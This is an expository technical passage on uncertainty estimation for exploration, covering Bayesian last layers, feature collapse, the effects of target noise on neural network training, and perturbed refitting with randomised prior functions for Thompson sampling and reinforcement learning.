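Researchers had applied Bayesian inference to the last layer alone since at least 2010, but its use in Bayesian optimisation largely goes back to DNGO (Deep Networks for Global Optimization). Snoek, Rippel and colleagues developed DNGO in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) because they wanted to run hundreds of trials in parallel. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of observations for a Gaussian process, but for DNGO it grows linearly with the number of observations and with the cube of the number of features. Their network had three hidden layers of about 50 units each. In less than a week, they used DNGO to choose about 2,500 settings for an image-captioning model that took 26.6 hours on average to train and evaluate.

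With ReLU activation functions, the estimated uncertainty could become extremely large, and the search explored too much. This happened because ReLU features have no upper limit and the epistemic variance grows with the square of their size. Snoek and colleagues chose tanh units, whose values lie between −1 and 1. With 50 tanh features, the variance cannot exceed 50s²/a anywhere.

Their formula for expected improvement uses the total variance, so it also rewards noise, although this matters little when the noise is small.

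Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek applied the model to contextual bandits in 2018. *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) describes the procedure, in which all arms share one network but each has its own output weights and matrix A. The learner chooses arms by Thompson sampling, drawing a weight vector for every arm in each round.

In these methods, the network learns its features first and the Bayesian layer comes afterwards. An alternative is to train the features on the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all output weights. Each gradient step then needs the whole data set, and the resulting posterior is often far too narrow. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace this objective with a lower bound. They give w a normal distribution with mean m and covariance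 S, and train m, S and the network together to maximise

Σ [log N(yₜ; h(xₜ)'m, s²) − h(xₜ)'Sh(xₜ)/(2s²)] − KL

Here N is the normal density, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of w from its prior. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises uncertainty at the options already tried. The KL term prevents S from shrinking to zero. Because the sum has one term per observation, ordinary training on small batches works.

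In the one-direction example from the linear model, suppose there are n observations at h = 1 and the noise variance and prior variance are both 1. The part of the objective that depends on S is then −nS/2 − (S − log S)/2, which is largest at S = 1/(n + 1), the exact epistemic variance. In *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training*, Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues (2024) prove the general result that, for fixed features, the best variational distribution is the exact posterior, so the variational method need not lose accuracy here.

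Brunzema and colleagues use this equivalence to save time in Bayesian optimisation. After most trials, they keep the features fixed and update only the linear posterior with the new observation. They retrain the whole network only when the model's predictive distribution assigned the new outcome a low probability. This performed slightly worse than retraining after every trial on the classic test functions, but took much less computing time.

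With a Bayesian output layer, Thompson sampling can draw a single vector of output weights, w, and maximise the resulting function by gradient ascent. Because the same draw applies to every option, near-duplicates do not attract the extra exploration that they can in Neural Thompson Sampling.

*Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (Taylor, Mueller and Bessac, 2026) extends the idea to surrogates that learn from several sources of the same kind of data, such as several time series. It puts a Wishart prior on the inverse noise covariance and a matrix-normal prior on the output weights. These priors are conditionally conjugate, so the updates for the last layer have a closed form and can retain the dependence between weights. The hidden weights also have approximate distributions, whereas most Bayesian last layers use point estimates for them.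 The surrogates predicted both scalar and time-series data better than surrogates trained on a single source, with better uncertainty estimates.

### Feature collapse

Suppose that a network has two last-layer features, that the ridge strength and the noise variance are both 1, and that nine observations share the feature vector (1, 0). Then

A = [10 0; 0 1]

Now consider two inputs that nobody has tried, P and Q. The network maps P to (0, 1) and Q to (1, 0).

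| Input | Feature vector | Epistemic variance | Variance of next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine observed inputs | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| New input P | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| New input Q | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.1 |

P and Q are equally new, but the regression treats Q as identical to the nine inputs already tried. If both predictions are 1 below the value of the best known option, a Thompson draw exceeds that value 16% of the time for P but only 0.08% for Q. Further trials of the nine familiar inputs would reduce the variance at Q even more.

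In feature collapse, as here, the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as familiar ones. Its prediction for Q is therefore also the same, so a search would overlook Q even if it were the best option. The error tends to persist because a search that never tries Q never collects the outcome that could train the network to separate Q from the familiar inputs.

Training a network to predict outcomes does not make it preserve differences between inputs that have not helped it predict, and discarding those differences is also how it generalises. If Q does behave like the nine observed inputs, 0.1 is the right variance, but we cannot tell whether it does from data on those nine inputs.

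Some training objectives encourage collapse. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of learned features. Its objective includes a penalty of half the log determinant of the outcomes' covariance matrix. For two observations with feature vectors of length 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is 1.0201 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0.0201 if they coincide, so merging them reduces the penalty by 1.96. Once the network fits the data, training can improve the objective further mainly by reducing this penalty.

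The marginal likelihood of a Bayesian last layer contains the same penalty. The variational bound equals that likelihood when the distribution of w is exact, so in principle the bound does not remove the incentive. Harrison and colleagues did not see severe over-concentration in their experiments, which they attribute to the randomness of training on small batches.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) points out that no amount of diversity among output layers can undo a collapse in the features they share. A stress test in *CLAPS* (2025) shows the effect with a fixed network. One group of shifted inputs was far from the training data in both the raw inputs and the features. Another was far away in the raw inputs, but its features stayed within the normal range. For this second group, the prediction error changed substantially while the last-layer uncertainty stayed modest.

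### How much do the earlier layers add?

Full gradients retain some of the information that the last layer discards. In the earlier example of a network whose prediction did not depend on x₂, the full-gradient variance after one observation at (1, 0) was 2/3 there and 5/3 at (1, 1). The network's only last-layer feature is max(0, x₁), so a Bayesian last layer gives a variance of 1/2 at both inputs, even though only the first was observed.

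The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says that last-layer methods ignore epistemic uncertainty in the features themselves. Many researchers regard this omission as the main limitation of these methods. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) says that a variational last layer can express only normal distributions and gives poor uncertainty estimates when data are sparse.

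*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026), the largest direct comparison, found little practical difference between linearising the same trained networks in all their weights and in only the last layer. The last-layer version had the better average log-likelihood on seven of nine regression data sets, though many of the gaps were within the margin of error. Results were also nearly equal on image classification, including tests with unfamiliar images. With the language model GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the two versions were about equally good at identifying wrong answers. The full version took 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes of memory, and the last-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes.

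Wilson and colleagues also compared the two versions mathematically, by marginal likelihood, for randomly initialised networks. The last-layer version did worse only when there were far more observations than units in each layer, and in their experiments this disadvantage disappeared with training. They conclude that a network's epistemic uncertainty comes from how it uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

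The experiments only partly support that conclusion. Both versions linearise around one trained network, so neither accounts for very different features that would fit the data equally well. Test inputs from the training distribution also rarely reveal a collapse. Wilson and colleagues did not run a search, which is a harder test because it selects its own inputs. Their results are good evidence that the full gradient is seldom worth ten times the computing time, but weaker evidence that the last layer is enough for exploration.

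### Features that preserve distance

The usual remedy for collapse is to make the features roughly preserve distances between inputs. The requirement, called a bi-Lipschitz condition, is that two inputs a distance d apart have feature vectors between L₁d and L₂d apart, for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps the features smooth enough to generalise.

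van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to impose it. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss, but training can become unstable. A reversible network guarantees the condition but needs far more memory. They chose the third way, spectral normalisation combined with residual connections.

Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weight matrix so that the layer stretches distances by at most a chosen factor. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + r(x). If r stretches distances by at most c, and c is less than 1, two inputs a distance d apart remain at least (1 − c)d apart. With c = 0.5, one block can at most halve a distance, but twelve blocks could shrink it 4,096-fold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit for each layer to 3, which is too high to guarantee that c is less than 1, because lower limits reduced accuracy.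 They acknowledge that the layers that reduce image resolution do not satisfy the condition either. The evidence for their method is therefore experimental.

In a toy problem with two classes, an unconstrained network mapped the plane onto a line and placed an unrelated point on top of the training data, while the constrained network kept that point separate from the data. A larger test used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals, and measured how often an image of a house number received a higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 image. For one deep kernel method, the score was 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. For another, the constraint raised the score from 0.876 to 0.958.

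However, the constrained and unconstrained versions also had different architectures. The unconstrained ones used an older design without residual connections. An ordinary residual network with no constraint scored 0.932 on the same test, so much of the improvement may come from the architecture. Harrison and colleagues compared methods on a single residual architecture. Their variational last layer scored 0.969 without a distance constraint, while SNGP, which uses spectral normalisation, scored 0.960.

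*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) recommends the remedy for any method that measures uncertainty by an input's position in feature space, and researchers still use it, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026). In a search, though, the remedy is limited because a network cannot preserve all distances if it has fewer features than the inputs have independent dimensions. Distance between raw inputs may also be a poor guide to what is worth exploring, since two photographs of the same object can differ in nearly every pixel.

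Preserving distance is also not enough if the output layer is linear. Suppose the search in the example also makes nine observations at (0, 1). Then A = 10I, and every feature vector of length 1 has a variance of 0.1, including (0.6, 0.8), where there are no data. This variance is correct if the outcome is linear in the features, but too low if it is not. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this problem in SNGP, which approximates a Gaussian process by a linear model on a fixed number of features. After 1,000 observations, its uncertainty was high in a gap between two groups of data. After a million, all of them outside the gap, its uncertainty was as low in the gap as among the data. Their method puts a Gaussian process on the features, so its uncertainty depends on the distance to the observed feature vectors and stays high in the gap.

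### When retraining changes the features

The linear posterior assumes that h(x) stays the same, but every round of training changes it. Suppose retraining swaps the two features in the example, so that the nine observed inputs now have the vector (0, 1). The old matrix then gives these inputs a variance of 1, and gives 0.1 to any unfamiliar input the network now maps to (1, 0). The search would therefore favor the observed inputs over the unfamiliar ones.

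Nabati and colleagues measured this drift by tracking the neural tangent kernel between two fixed inputs during training. The kernel changed in all the networks, which had 50 to 1,024 units, but it changed less in the wider ones.

The simplest remedy is to store every observation and recompute Z and A after each retraining, as Riquelme and colleagues did. In the example, this gives the correct matrix, with 1 and 10 on its diagonal. Over T rounds, memory grows in proportion to T and computation in proportion to T². This is not a problem for Bayesian optimisation with a few hundred trials. A bandit that retrains after each of 5,000 rounds would compute about 12.5 million feature vectors. Nabati and colleagues retrained their full-memory version only every 400 rounds.

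Keeping only recent observations is cheaper, but the learner then forgets how often it has tried older options. Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, proposed likelihood matching to carry this information over to the new features. The learner stores a limited number of inputs and looks for a new covariance matrix P that gives each stored input the same variance as before:

h_new(x)'P h_new(x) = h_old(x)'C h_old(x)

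Here C is the old covariance matrix. P must have no negative eigenvalues, because variances cannot be negative. In the version by Nabati and colleagues, the learner adjusts P by gradient descent each time it updates the network, and sets any negative eigenvalues to zero. The prior mean comes from the network's current output weights. For D features and n stored observations, memory for data grows with n instead of T, and total time grows as T(D² + n).

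The method matches the variance only at the stored inputs. In the example, C has 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal. Matching the nine inputs at their new position (0, 1) correctly changes the second entry to 0.1. If the network now maps no stored input to (1, 0), the first entry stays at 0.1 even though no input has been tried there. A sudden swap is an extreme case, but it shows that likelihood matching can leave the model overconfident about untried inputs.

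Likelihood matching nevertheless worked well in tests on 11 data sets. Nabati and colleagues scaled the rewards so that 0 matched random choice and 1 matched the best method on each data set. With 100 stored observations per arm, likelihood matching averaged 0.917, compared with 0.914 for full memory and 0.588 for limited memory without matching. Matching only the mean gave 0.572, so the benefit came from the covariance. Continuing to add to the old matrix as if the features had not changed gave 0.832, which suggests that forgetting old observations did more harm than the drift in features. The near-tie with full memory is partly due to the update schedule, since the limited-memory learner updated its network every round. On the epileptic seizure data set, full memory scored 1.000 and likelihood matching only 0.684.

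Brunzema and colleagues found that starting each retraining from new random weights often led to better exploration than continuing from the previous weights. A restarted network learns somewhat different features, so it may separate inputs that the previous network mapped to the same vector. No posterior over the previous network's output weights could separate those inputs.

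## What does a network learn when noise is added to its training target?

Adding random noise to a network's training targets makes its predictions vary, as does restarting it from new random weights. For each observed outcome y, the learner draws a number u with mean zero and variance τ² and trains the network on y + u. This takes little computation because it requires neither a matrix nor a posterior. What the network learns depends on whether the learner draws the noise once or at every training step, and on whether the network outputs only a prediction or also a variance.

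### Fresh noise at every step

Suppose the learner draws new noise at every gradient step and trains with squared error. Expanding the square gives

(y + u − f(x))² = (y − f(x))² + 2u(y − f(x)) + u²

The noise has mean zero and is independent of y and of the current weights, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to τ², which leaves

E[(y + u − f(x))²] = (y − f(x))² + τ²

The constant τ² does not depend on the weights, so the same function minimises the expected loss with or without the noise. *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* derived this result in 1996 for weak noise and concluded that noise on the outputs cannot improve generalisation.

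Noise added to the inputs, unlike noise added to the target, penalises steep functions. If e is a small disturbance of x, then f(x + e) is roughly f(x) + e f'(x), so the expected loss gains a term proportional to f'(x)². *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* proves that training with input noise amounts to adding a penalty of this kind.

Target noise leaves the expected loss unchanged but alters each weight update. With learning rate η, it adds ηu g(x) to the ordinary update, where u is the noise and g(x) is the gradient of the prediction. *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes the algorithm in this form, as ordinary gradient descent on small batches plus a mean-zero noise term.

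The extra term makes the predictions jitter around the fit. Take a single prediction c for one option, with the update c ← c + η(y + u − c). After many steps, the added noise contributes a variance of

ητ²/(2 − η)

to c. With τ² = 1 and η = 0.01, this is 0.005. The formula contains the learning rate and the noise variance but not the number of observations, so the jitter is as large after 10,000 observations as after 100, while the epistemic variance falls a hundredfold. A learner could lower η to match, but to do so correctly for every option it would already have to know the epistemic variance.

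*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) reports a matching result for linear models. The test loss that label noise causes is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so it disappears as the learning rate goes to zero. The training loss never falls below half the variance of the label noise.

The jitter also occurs in the wrong directions. Each noisy update moves the weights along g(x) for some input x already in the data. In the linear model with two directions, where the learner has observed only the first, the noise never moves the second weight, even though that weight's epistemic variance is still at its prior value of 1.

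### Why noisy labels can still improve accuracy

Noisy labels often make networks more accurate, even though the 1996 result seems to rule this out. This happens because a large network has many weight settings that fit the data equally well, and the noise influences which of them training reaches.

Suppose the prediction is the product of two weights, vw, and the target is 1. The weights (4, 1/4) and (1, 1) both fit exactly. Starting from an exact fit, one noisy step changes v to v + ηuw and w to w + ηuv. When we square both and subtract, the cross terms cancel:

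new (v² − w²) = (v² − w²)(1 − η²u²)

On average, each such step reduces the imbalance between the weights by a fraction η²τ², or 1% when η = 0.1 and τ² = 1. The weights drift from (4, 1/4) towards (1, 1), which researchers call a flatter solution because a small change in the weights affects the prediction less there. The squared derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights add up to 2 at (1, 1), compared with about 16 at (4, 1/4).

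Blanc, Damian and others earlier found a drift on the order of the squared step size times the noise variance, in the limit of small steps. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a two-factor model and finds that finite steps make the drift somewhat faster.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and randomly changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels afresh at each step. Test accuracy rose by about 1.5%. They also prove that, in a two-layer linear network, label noise moves training from a regime in which the weights barely change to one in which the network learns features. The number of steps this takes is inversely proportional to the noise variance and to the square of the learning rate.

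Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, prove a larger benefit in an idealised problem. Each input has one patch that carries a weak signal of the label and another that is pure noise. Ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise patches and ends with a test error of at least 0.24. Flipping a small share of the labels at each step prevents this memorisation, and the test error approaches zero when the inputs have enough dimensions.

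Their proof uses the logistic loss, for which label noise does more than add a constant to the expected loss. Huang and colleagues note that flipping labels is equivalent on average to label smoothing, which trains the network on softened labels. If the true label is always 1 and the learner flips it 10% of the time, the best prediction is 0.9, however many examples the network sees. The gap between 0.9 and 1 comes from the flipping rate the engineer chose, so it does not show how much data supports the prediction.

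The benefit also depends on the noise and the optimiser. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), label noise that was uneven across directions led to sharper solutions in all four models tested. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) proves that, with fresh label noise, the optimiser Adam has its own implicit penalty, which favours a particular kind of flatness.

Adding noise to the labels can therefore regularise a network, and a more accurate surrogate can help a search. But exploration requires knowing how much the functions that fit the data disagree, and regularisation only selects one of them.

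### Noise drawn once for one network

A learner can instead draw the noise once, store the noisy outcomes and train a single network on them, which produces a single shifted fit. For one option with n observations, the noise shifts the least-squares prediction from the average outcome by the average of the n noise values. This shift has a standard deviation of τ/√n, which is 0.1 when n = 100 and the noise variance τ² is 1.

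The typical size of the shift depends on the amount of data, but the learner gets only one shift and cannot separate it from the rest of the prediction. If the network predicts 1.07, the prediction without added noise might have been 1.0 or 1.1. The added noise gives the learner no interval around the prediction and makes the prediction less accurate. If the real noise also has variance 1, the expected squared error doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

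A spread in the predictions would appear only if the network were refit several times with new noise each time. *Neural Design for Genetic Perturbation Experiments* (2022) includes a method that does this by training several networks on separately perturbed copies of the data.

### A network that also predicts a variance

If the aim is a measure of uncertainty, the obvious step is to have the network output one. Nix and Weigend introduced such a network in 1994. It has two outputs, a prediction μ(x) and a variance v(x), and it trains on the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. With target noise, and leaving out a constant, the loss for one observation is

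(y + u − μ)²/(2v) + ½ log v

The best μ is the mean outcome. Let R be the average squared error at x, so that the average loss is R/(2v) + ½ log v. Its derivative with respect to v is zero when v = R. Since the real noise and the added noise are independent,

v = s² + τ²

The network learns the sum of s², the aleatoric variance of the real noise, and τ², the variance of the added noise. Neither falls as data accumulate. Subtracting the known τ² leaves s², which a network trained without target noise would also have learned.

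*DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) tested whether networks recover noise of a known size. In one experiment, the researchers generated 90,000 training points from straight lines, with outcomes between 0 and 2, and added normal noise to the outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Other experiments added noise to the inputs or used simulated images of galaxies. In every experiment, the predicted aleatoric uncertainty rose with the added noise.

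The absolute size of the estimates was less reliable. Nevin and colleagues counted an estimate as calibrated if the true value lay within one standard deviation of the network's predictions. By this test, ensembles of ten mean-and-variance networks were calibrated in seven of twelve experiments, and a single-network method called deep evidential regression was calibrated in two. The derivation therefore predicts the direction better than the exact value. The estimates still differ greatly from epistemic uncertainty, because 90,000 measurements with a noise of 0.1 would determine a single average to within about 0.0003.

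The loss has no term that would make the predicted variance large in regions without data, so the output there is whatever the network happens to extrapolate. In *NOMU*, Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2021) trained a mean-and-variance network on a few noiseless points from a standard test function. The predicted standard deviation was almost the same everywhere, including far from the data, where the predictions were badly wrong.

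They then worked out that a UCB search for the maximum, using the predicted standard deviation, would next choose x = −1, which it had already evaluated. Without noise in the evaluations, repeating that one gives no new information, so the search would choose the same point in every later round and never find the true maximum near x = 1. Multiplying the standard deviation by a larger constant would not help, because a bonus that is nearly equal everywhere does not change which point scores highest.

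If every option has the same exploration bonus, adding target noise of equal variance to each one keeps the bonuses equal. The search is then greedy, however much noise the learner adds.

If the real noise differs between options, the bonus attracts the search to the noisiest ones. Researchers on curiosity-driven agents call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent that seeks surprising observations can spend all its time in front of a screen that shows random images. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested agents with screens of random pixels and of random photographs. The comparison agents got stuck at the pixel screen, but an agent that estimated the aleatoric uncertainty avoided it. A predicted variance is thus useful for identifying noise that the search should ignore.

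*Large-Batch, Iteration-Efficient Neural Bayesian Design Optimization* (2023) reports a direct test in Bayesian optimisation. Its surrogate is an ensemble that normally guides the search by epistemic uncertainty alone. Adding aleatoric uncertainty to the exploration score did not improve results on one standard test problem and appeared to delay convergence on two others. These problems have little noise, so the test is less informative about problems with a lot of noise.

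### One option observed 100 times

Suppose a learner has observed one option 100 times, and the real noise, the added noise and the prior on the option's value each have variance 1. By the formula for the linear model, the epistemic variance is 1/(100 + 1), or about 0.01. The variance output learns the sum of the two noise variances, 1 + 1 = 2.

| Observations of the option | True epistemic variance | Variance output | Jitter from fresh noise, learning rate 0.01 |
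|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not determined by the data | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.005 |

The row for zero observations applies to an option with its own weight, which observations of other options don't affect. The variance output is 200 times the epistemic variance at 100 observations and 20,000 times at 10,000, so no single factor can correct both.

The added noise describes scatter in outcomes. To read that scatter as doubt about the function is to confuse aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

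Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrate the difference between epistemic uncertainty and noise in outcomes with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. As the flips accumulate, the posterior for the probability of heads narrows around 0.5, while a learned distribution of outcomes puts its mass at 0 and 1. Heiss and colleagues conclude that an estimator designed for data noise usually estimates model uncertainty badly. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that randomness in training, such as from a network's initial weights, should not lead the search to points where the uncertainty cannot be reduced.

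The argument applies to a single network trained on noisy targets, but not to the variance across repeated refits, because that variance can depend on the data as epistemic uncertainty should.

### Uncertain targets in value learning

In reinforcement learning, the target is often uncertain even without added noise. An agent typically learns the value of a state, meaning the long-run return it expects from there, by training on the reward it received plus its own estimate of the next state's value. If the agent is uncertain about the next state's value, it should also be uncertain about the current state's value.

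Lemma 2 of Osband and colleagues proves that squared error does not pass this uncertainty on. Let the target Y be normal with mean m₀ and variance σ₀². Let the agent's estimate X be an independent normal variable whose mean m and variance σ² the agent can choose. Then

E[(X − Y)²] = (m − m₀)² + σ² + σ₀²

The loss is smallest at m = m₀ and σ² = 0, so the agent learns the correct mean with no uncertainty. Any spread in the estimate adds to the loss. The target's variance σ₀² is again a constant, so increasing it with target noise raises the loss but does not change the solution.

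In their example, a state s₁ always leads to s₂ without a reward. With no discounting, both states have the same value, so the agent should be equally uncertain about them. Suppose its posterior for the value of s₂ has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and that at s₁ it can take a guaranteed reward of 1.5 instead of moving to s₂. Thompson sampling with the correct posterior would move to s₂ about 40% of the time, because that is the probability that the value of s₂ exceeds 1.5. After training with squared error, the agent assigns s₁ a value of exactly 1, so it always takes the guaranteed reward and never finds out what s₂ is worth.

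The failure comes from treating the two sides of the equation as independent, not from a limited network or a poor approximation at s₂, where the agent's posterior is exact. If X and Y were the same random variable, X − Y would always be zero and the estimate could keep its full spread. An agent can achieve this by training each sampled value function on targets computed from that same function.

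Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma may be little more than advice against squared error in this setting, but they note that most work applying variational inference to reinforcement learning used this loss. A loss that compares whole distributions could pass on the target's spread, but the result would represent epistemic uncertainty only if the target's spread already did.

### What constant noise does to choices

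Suppose that two arms differ in expected reward by 0.2 and that the learner's estimates of both are already correct. In every round, it adds a fresh normal random number with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each estimate and picks the arm with the higher score. The difference between the two random numbers has a standard deviation of 0.5√2, or about 0.71. The worse arm therefore wins with probability

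Φ(−0.2/0.71) ≈ 0.39

The learner keeps choosing the worse option 39% of the time, no matter how many rounds it runs. It loses 0.2 each time, which adds up to about 780 over 10,000 rounds and about 7,800 over 100,000.

In Thompson sampling, the spread of the sampled values shrinks as data arrive. If outcomes have variance 1 and the prior is very wide, the posterior standard deviation of an arm's mean after n trials is 1/√n. The next table gives the probability of drawing a higher value for the worse arm than for the better one, assuming that the posterior means equal the true values.

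| Trials of each arm | Posterior standard deviation | Worse arm chosen, posterior sampling | Worse arm chosen, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 39% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.08% | 39% |

A standard deviation of 0.5 is right for a learner that has tried each arm four times. With constant noise, the learner keeps choosing as if it had tried each arm only four times, however many more trials it makes. Even a crude plan that splits the first 1,000 rounds evenly between the arms and then commits to the one with the higher average does much better, with a total regret of only about 100 over 10,000 rounds. Thompson sampling tries the worse arm less and less often, and in simple problems like this its total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

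Drawing scores using a network's predicted variance is worse still. If the real and added noise each have variance 1, each score has variance 2, and the learner picks the worse arm 46% of the time, losing about 920 over 10,000 rounds. Without the added noise it would lose about 890, so target noise only brings the choice closer to random.

Osband and colleagues give an extreme case in which the agent already knows the reward distributions of both actions. The first action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always gives slightly less than 1, say 0.9. An agent that samples from its beliefs about the expected rewards always chooses the second action. An agent that samples outcomes draws a 1 for the first action half the time and then chooses it, which lowers its reward by 0.4 on average. Its expected regret after 10,000 rounds is therefore 2,000.

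More generally, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that a small but constant error in the sampling distribution can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They also simulated two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favoured the worse arm. Over 100 rounds, sampling with 4.5 times the correct standard deviation produced more regret than exact Thompson sampling because it explored too much. Sampling with 0.3 times the correct standard deviation also produced more regret, because it mostly stayed with the worse arm. Both standard deviations were fixed multiples of the correct one, so they still shrank with more data, unlike constant noise.

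### Constant noise as dithering

Adding constant noise to the scores is a form of dithering. It favours options with higher estimates but ignores how much data supports each estimate. In the earlier three-arm example, it would still try the second and third arms equally often, because both average 0.4.

Phan and colleagues prove that a small amount of dithering can fix certain approximations that explore too little. In round t, the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with a probability that shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the probabilities add up to infinity. A probability of 1/t meets this condition and produces only about ten random picks in 10,000 rounds. Under their assumptions, regret per round then shrinks to zero. The random picks guarantee that the learner never abandons an arm for good, and because they become rare, the regret they add per round shrinks to zero.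 The regret added by constant noise does not shrink in this way.

Dithering is much less effective when a reward requires a sequence of correct actions. Osband and colleagues used a chain problem in which an agent moves left or right N times per episode. Each move to the right incurs a small penalty, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. The action that moves the agent right varies from state to state, so repeating one action does not solve the problem.

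An agent that has not yet found the reward has no reason to prefer moving right, and the small penalties discourage it. If each move is an independent coin toss, the agent reaches the reward with probability 1/2ᴺ, or about one episode in a million for N = 20. The experiments went up to N = 60. Larger noise does not help, because it cannot make the choice at any step better than a coin toss. The agent needs randomness that lasts the whole episode, for example by following a single randomly drawn value function that makes the far end of the chain look worth reaching at every step.

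## When does refitting to noisy targets produce real exploration?

Target noise can drive exploration if, before each choice, the learner draws new noise for every past outcome and refits the model to the noisy data. In this method, perturbed refitting, noise of variance τ² shifts the estimate for an option with n observations by an amount with variance τ²/n. Because the noise averages out, the spread of estimates across refits shrinks as n grows, as epistemic uncertainty should.

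A learner that always takes the best option under its latest refit therefore behaves much like Thompson sampling. It needs neither a matrix of gradients nor a variance output. Each refit is one function covering all options, so the estimated values of similar options rise and fall together. The linear model shows how close the match is and where it fails.

### The covariance of repeated refits

Let the added noise u have the same variance s² as the real noise. Ridge regression on the noisy outcomes gives the weights

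w = A⁻¹X'(y + u)

With the data held fixed, only A⁻¹X'u varies from one refit to the next, so the covariance across refits is

A⁻¹X'(s²I)XA⁻¹ = s²A⁻¹X'XA⁻¹

Since X'X = A − aI, this equals

s²A⁻¹ − s²aA⁻²

The first term is the exact posterior covariance. The covariance across perturbed refits is smaller by s²aA⁻², which is small in well-observed directions and large elsewhere. For one direction observed n times, with s² = a = 1, the variance across refits is n/(n + 1)², while the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1).

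| Observations n | Variance across refits | Posterior variance | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 99% |

The approximation is already good after nine observations. With no observations it fails completely, because there are no outcomes to add noise to, so every refit predicts exactly zero.

Suppose the learner has tried one option 99 times, with an average outcome of 0.5, and has never tried a second option that depends on a separate weight. Thompson sampling with the exact posterior would pick the second option about 31% of the time. Under perturbed refitting, the learner picks the second option only when noise pushes its estimate for the first below zero, which happens in fewer than one in a million refits.

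### A random draw from the prior supplies the missing term

Lemma 3 of *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact remedy. Ordinary ridge regression pulls the weights toward zero. The learner instead draws a random weight vector w₀ from the prior, which has covariance (s²/a)I, and pulls the weights toward that. For each refit it minimises

Σ(yᵢ + uᵢ − xᵢ'w)² + a‖w − w₀‖²

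The solution is

w = A⁻¹(X'(y + u) + aw₀)

The new term adds a²(s²/a)A⁻² = s²aA⁻² to the covariance, which is the missing amount. The mean does not change, so each refit is an exact sample from the posterior. In the one-direction example, the prior draw contributes 1/(n + 1)², bringing the total variance to 1/(n + 1).

The target noise accounts for uncertainty from scatter in the observed outcomes, and the prior draw accounts for uncertainty that existed before any data were observed. If outcomes have no scatter, as with a deterministic simulator, s² is zero, so the correct amount of target noise is also zero and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the prior draw. Target noise alone is therefore least useful in noiseless Bayesian optimisation.

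The lemma has a second form, in which the learner keeps the random function x'w₀ fixed and trains another function so that the sum fits the noisy data. The two forms are equivalent in a linear model but not in a neural network. The second worked much better in the deep reinforcement learning experiments. One likely reason is that a network has far more weights than outputs, so a prior belief is easier to impose on the outputs. The second form also separates the prior from the initial weights, which affect training.

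### Randomised least-squares value iteration

In reinforcement learning, the noise must also carry uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for this, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which Wen introduced in 2014.

Before each episode, the agent adds a fresh random number to every stored reward and draws random prior weights. It fits a function for the value of acting one step ahead, computes the targets for two steps ahead from it, and so on up to the length of the episode. It then acts greedily on the resulting value function until the episode ends.

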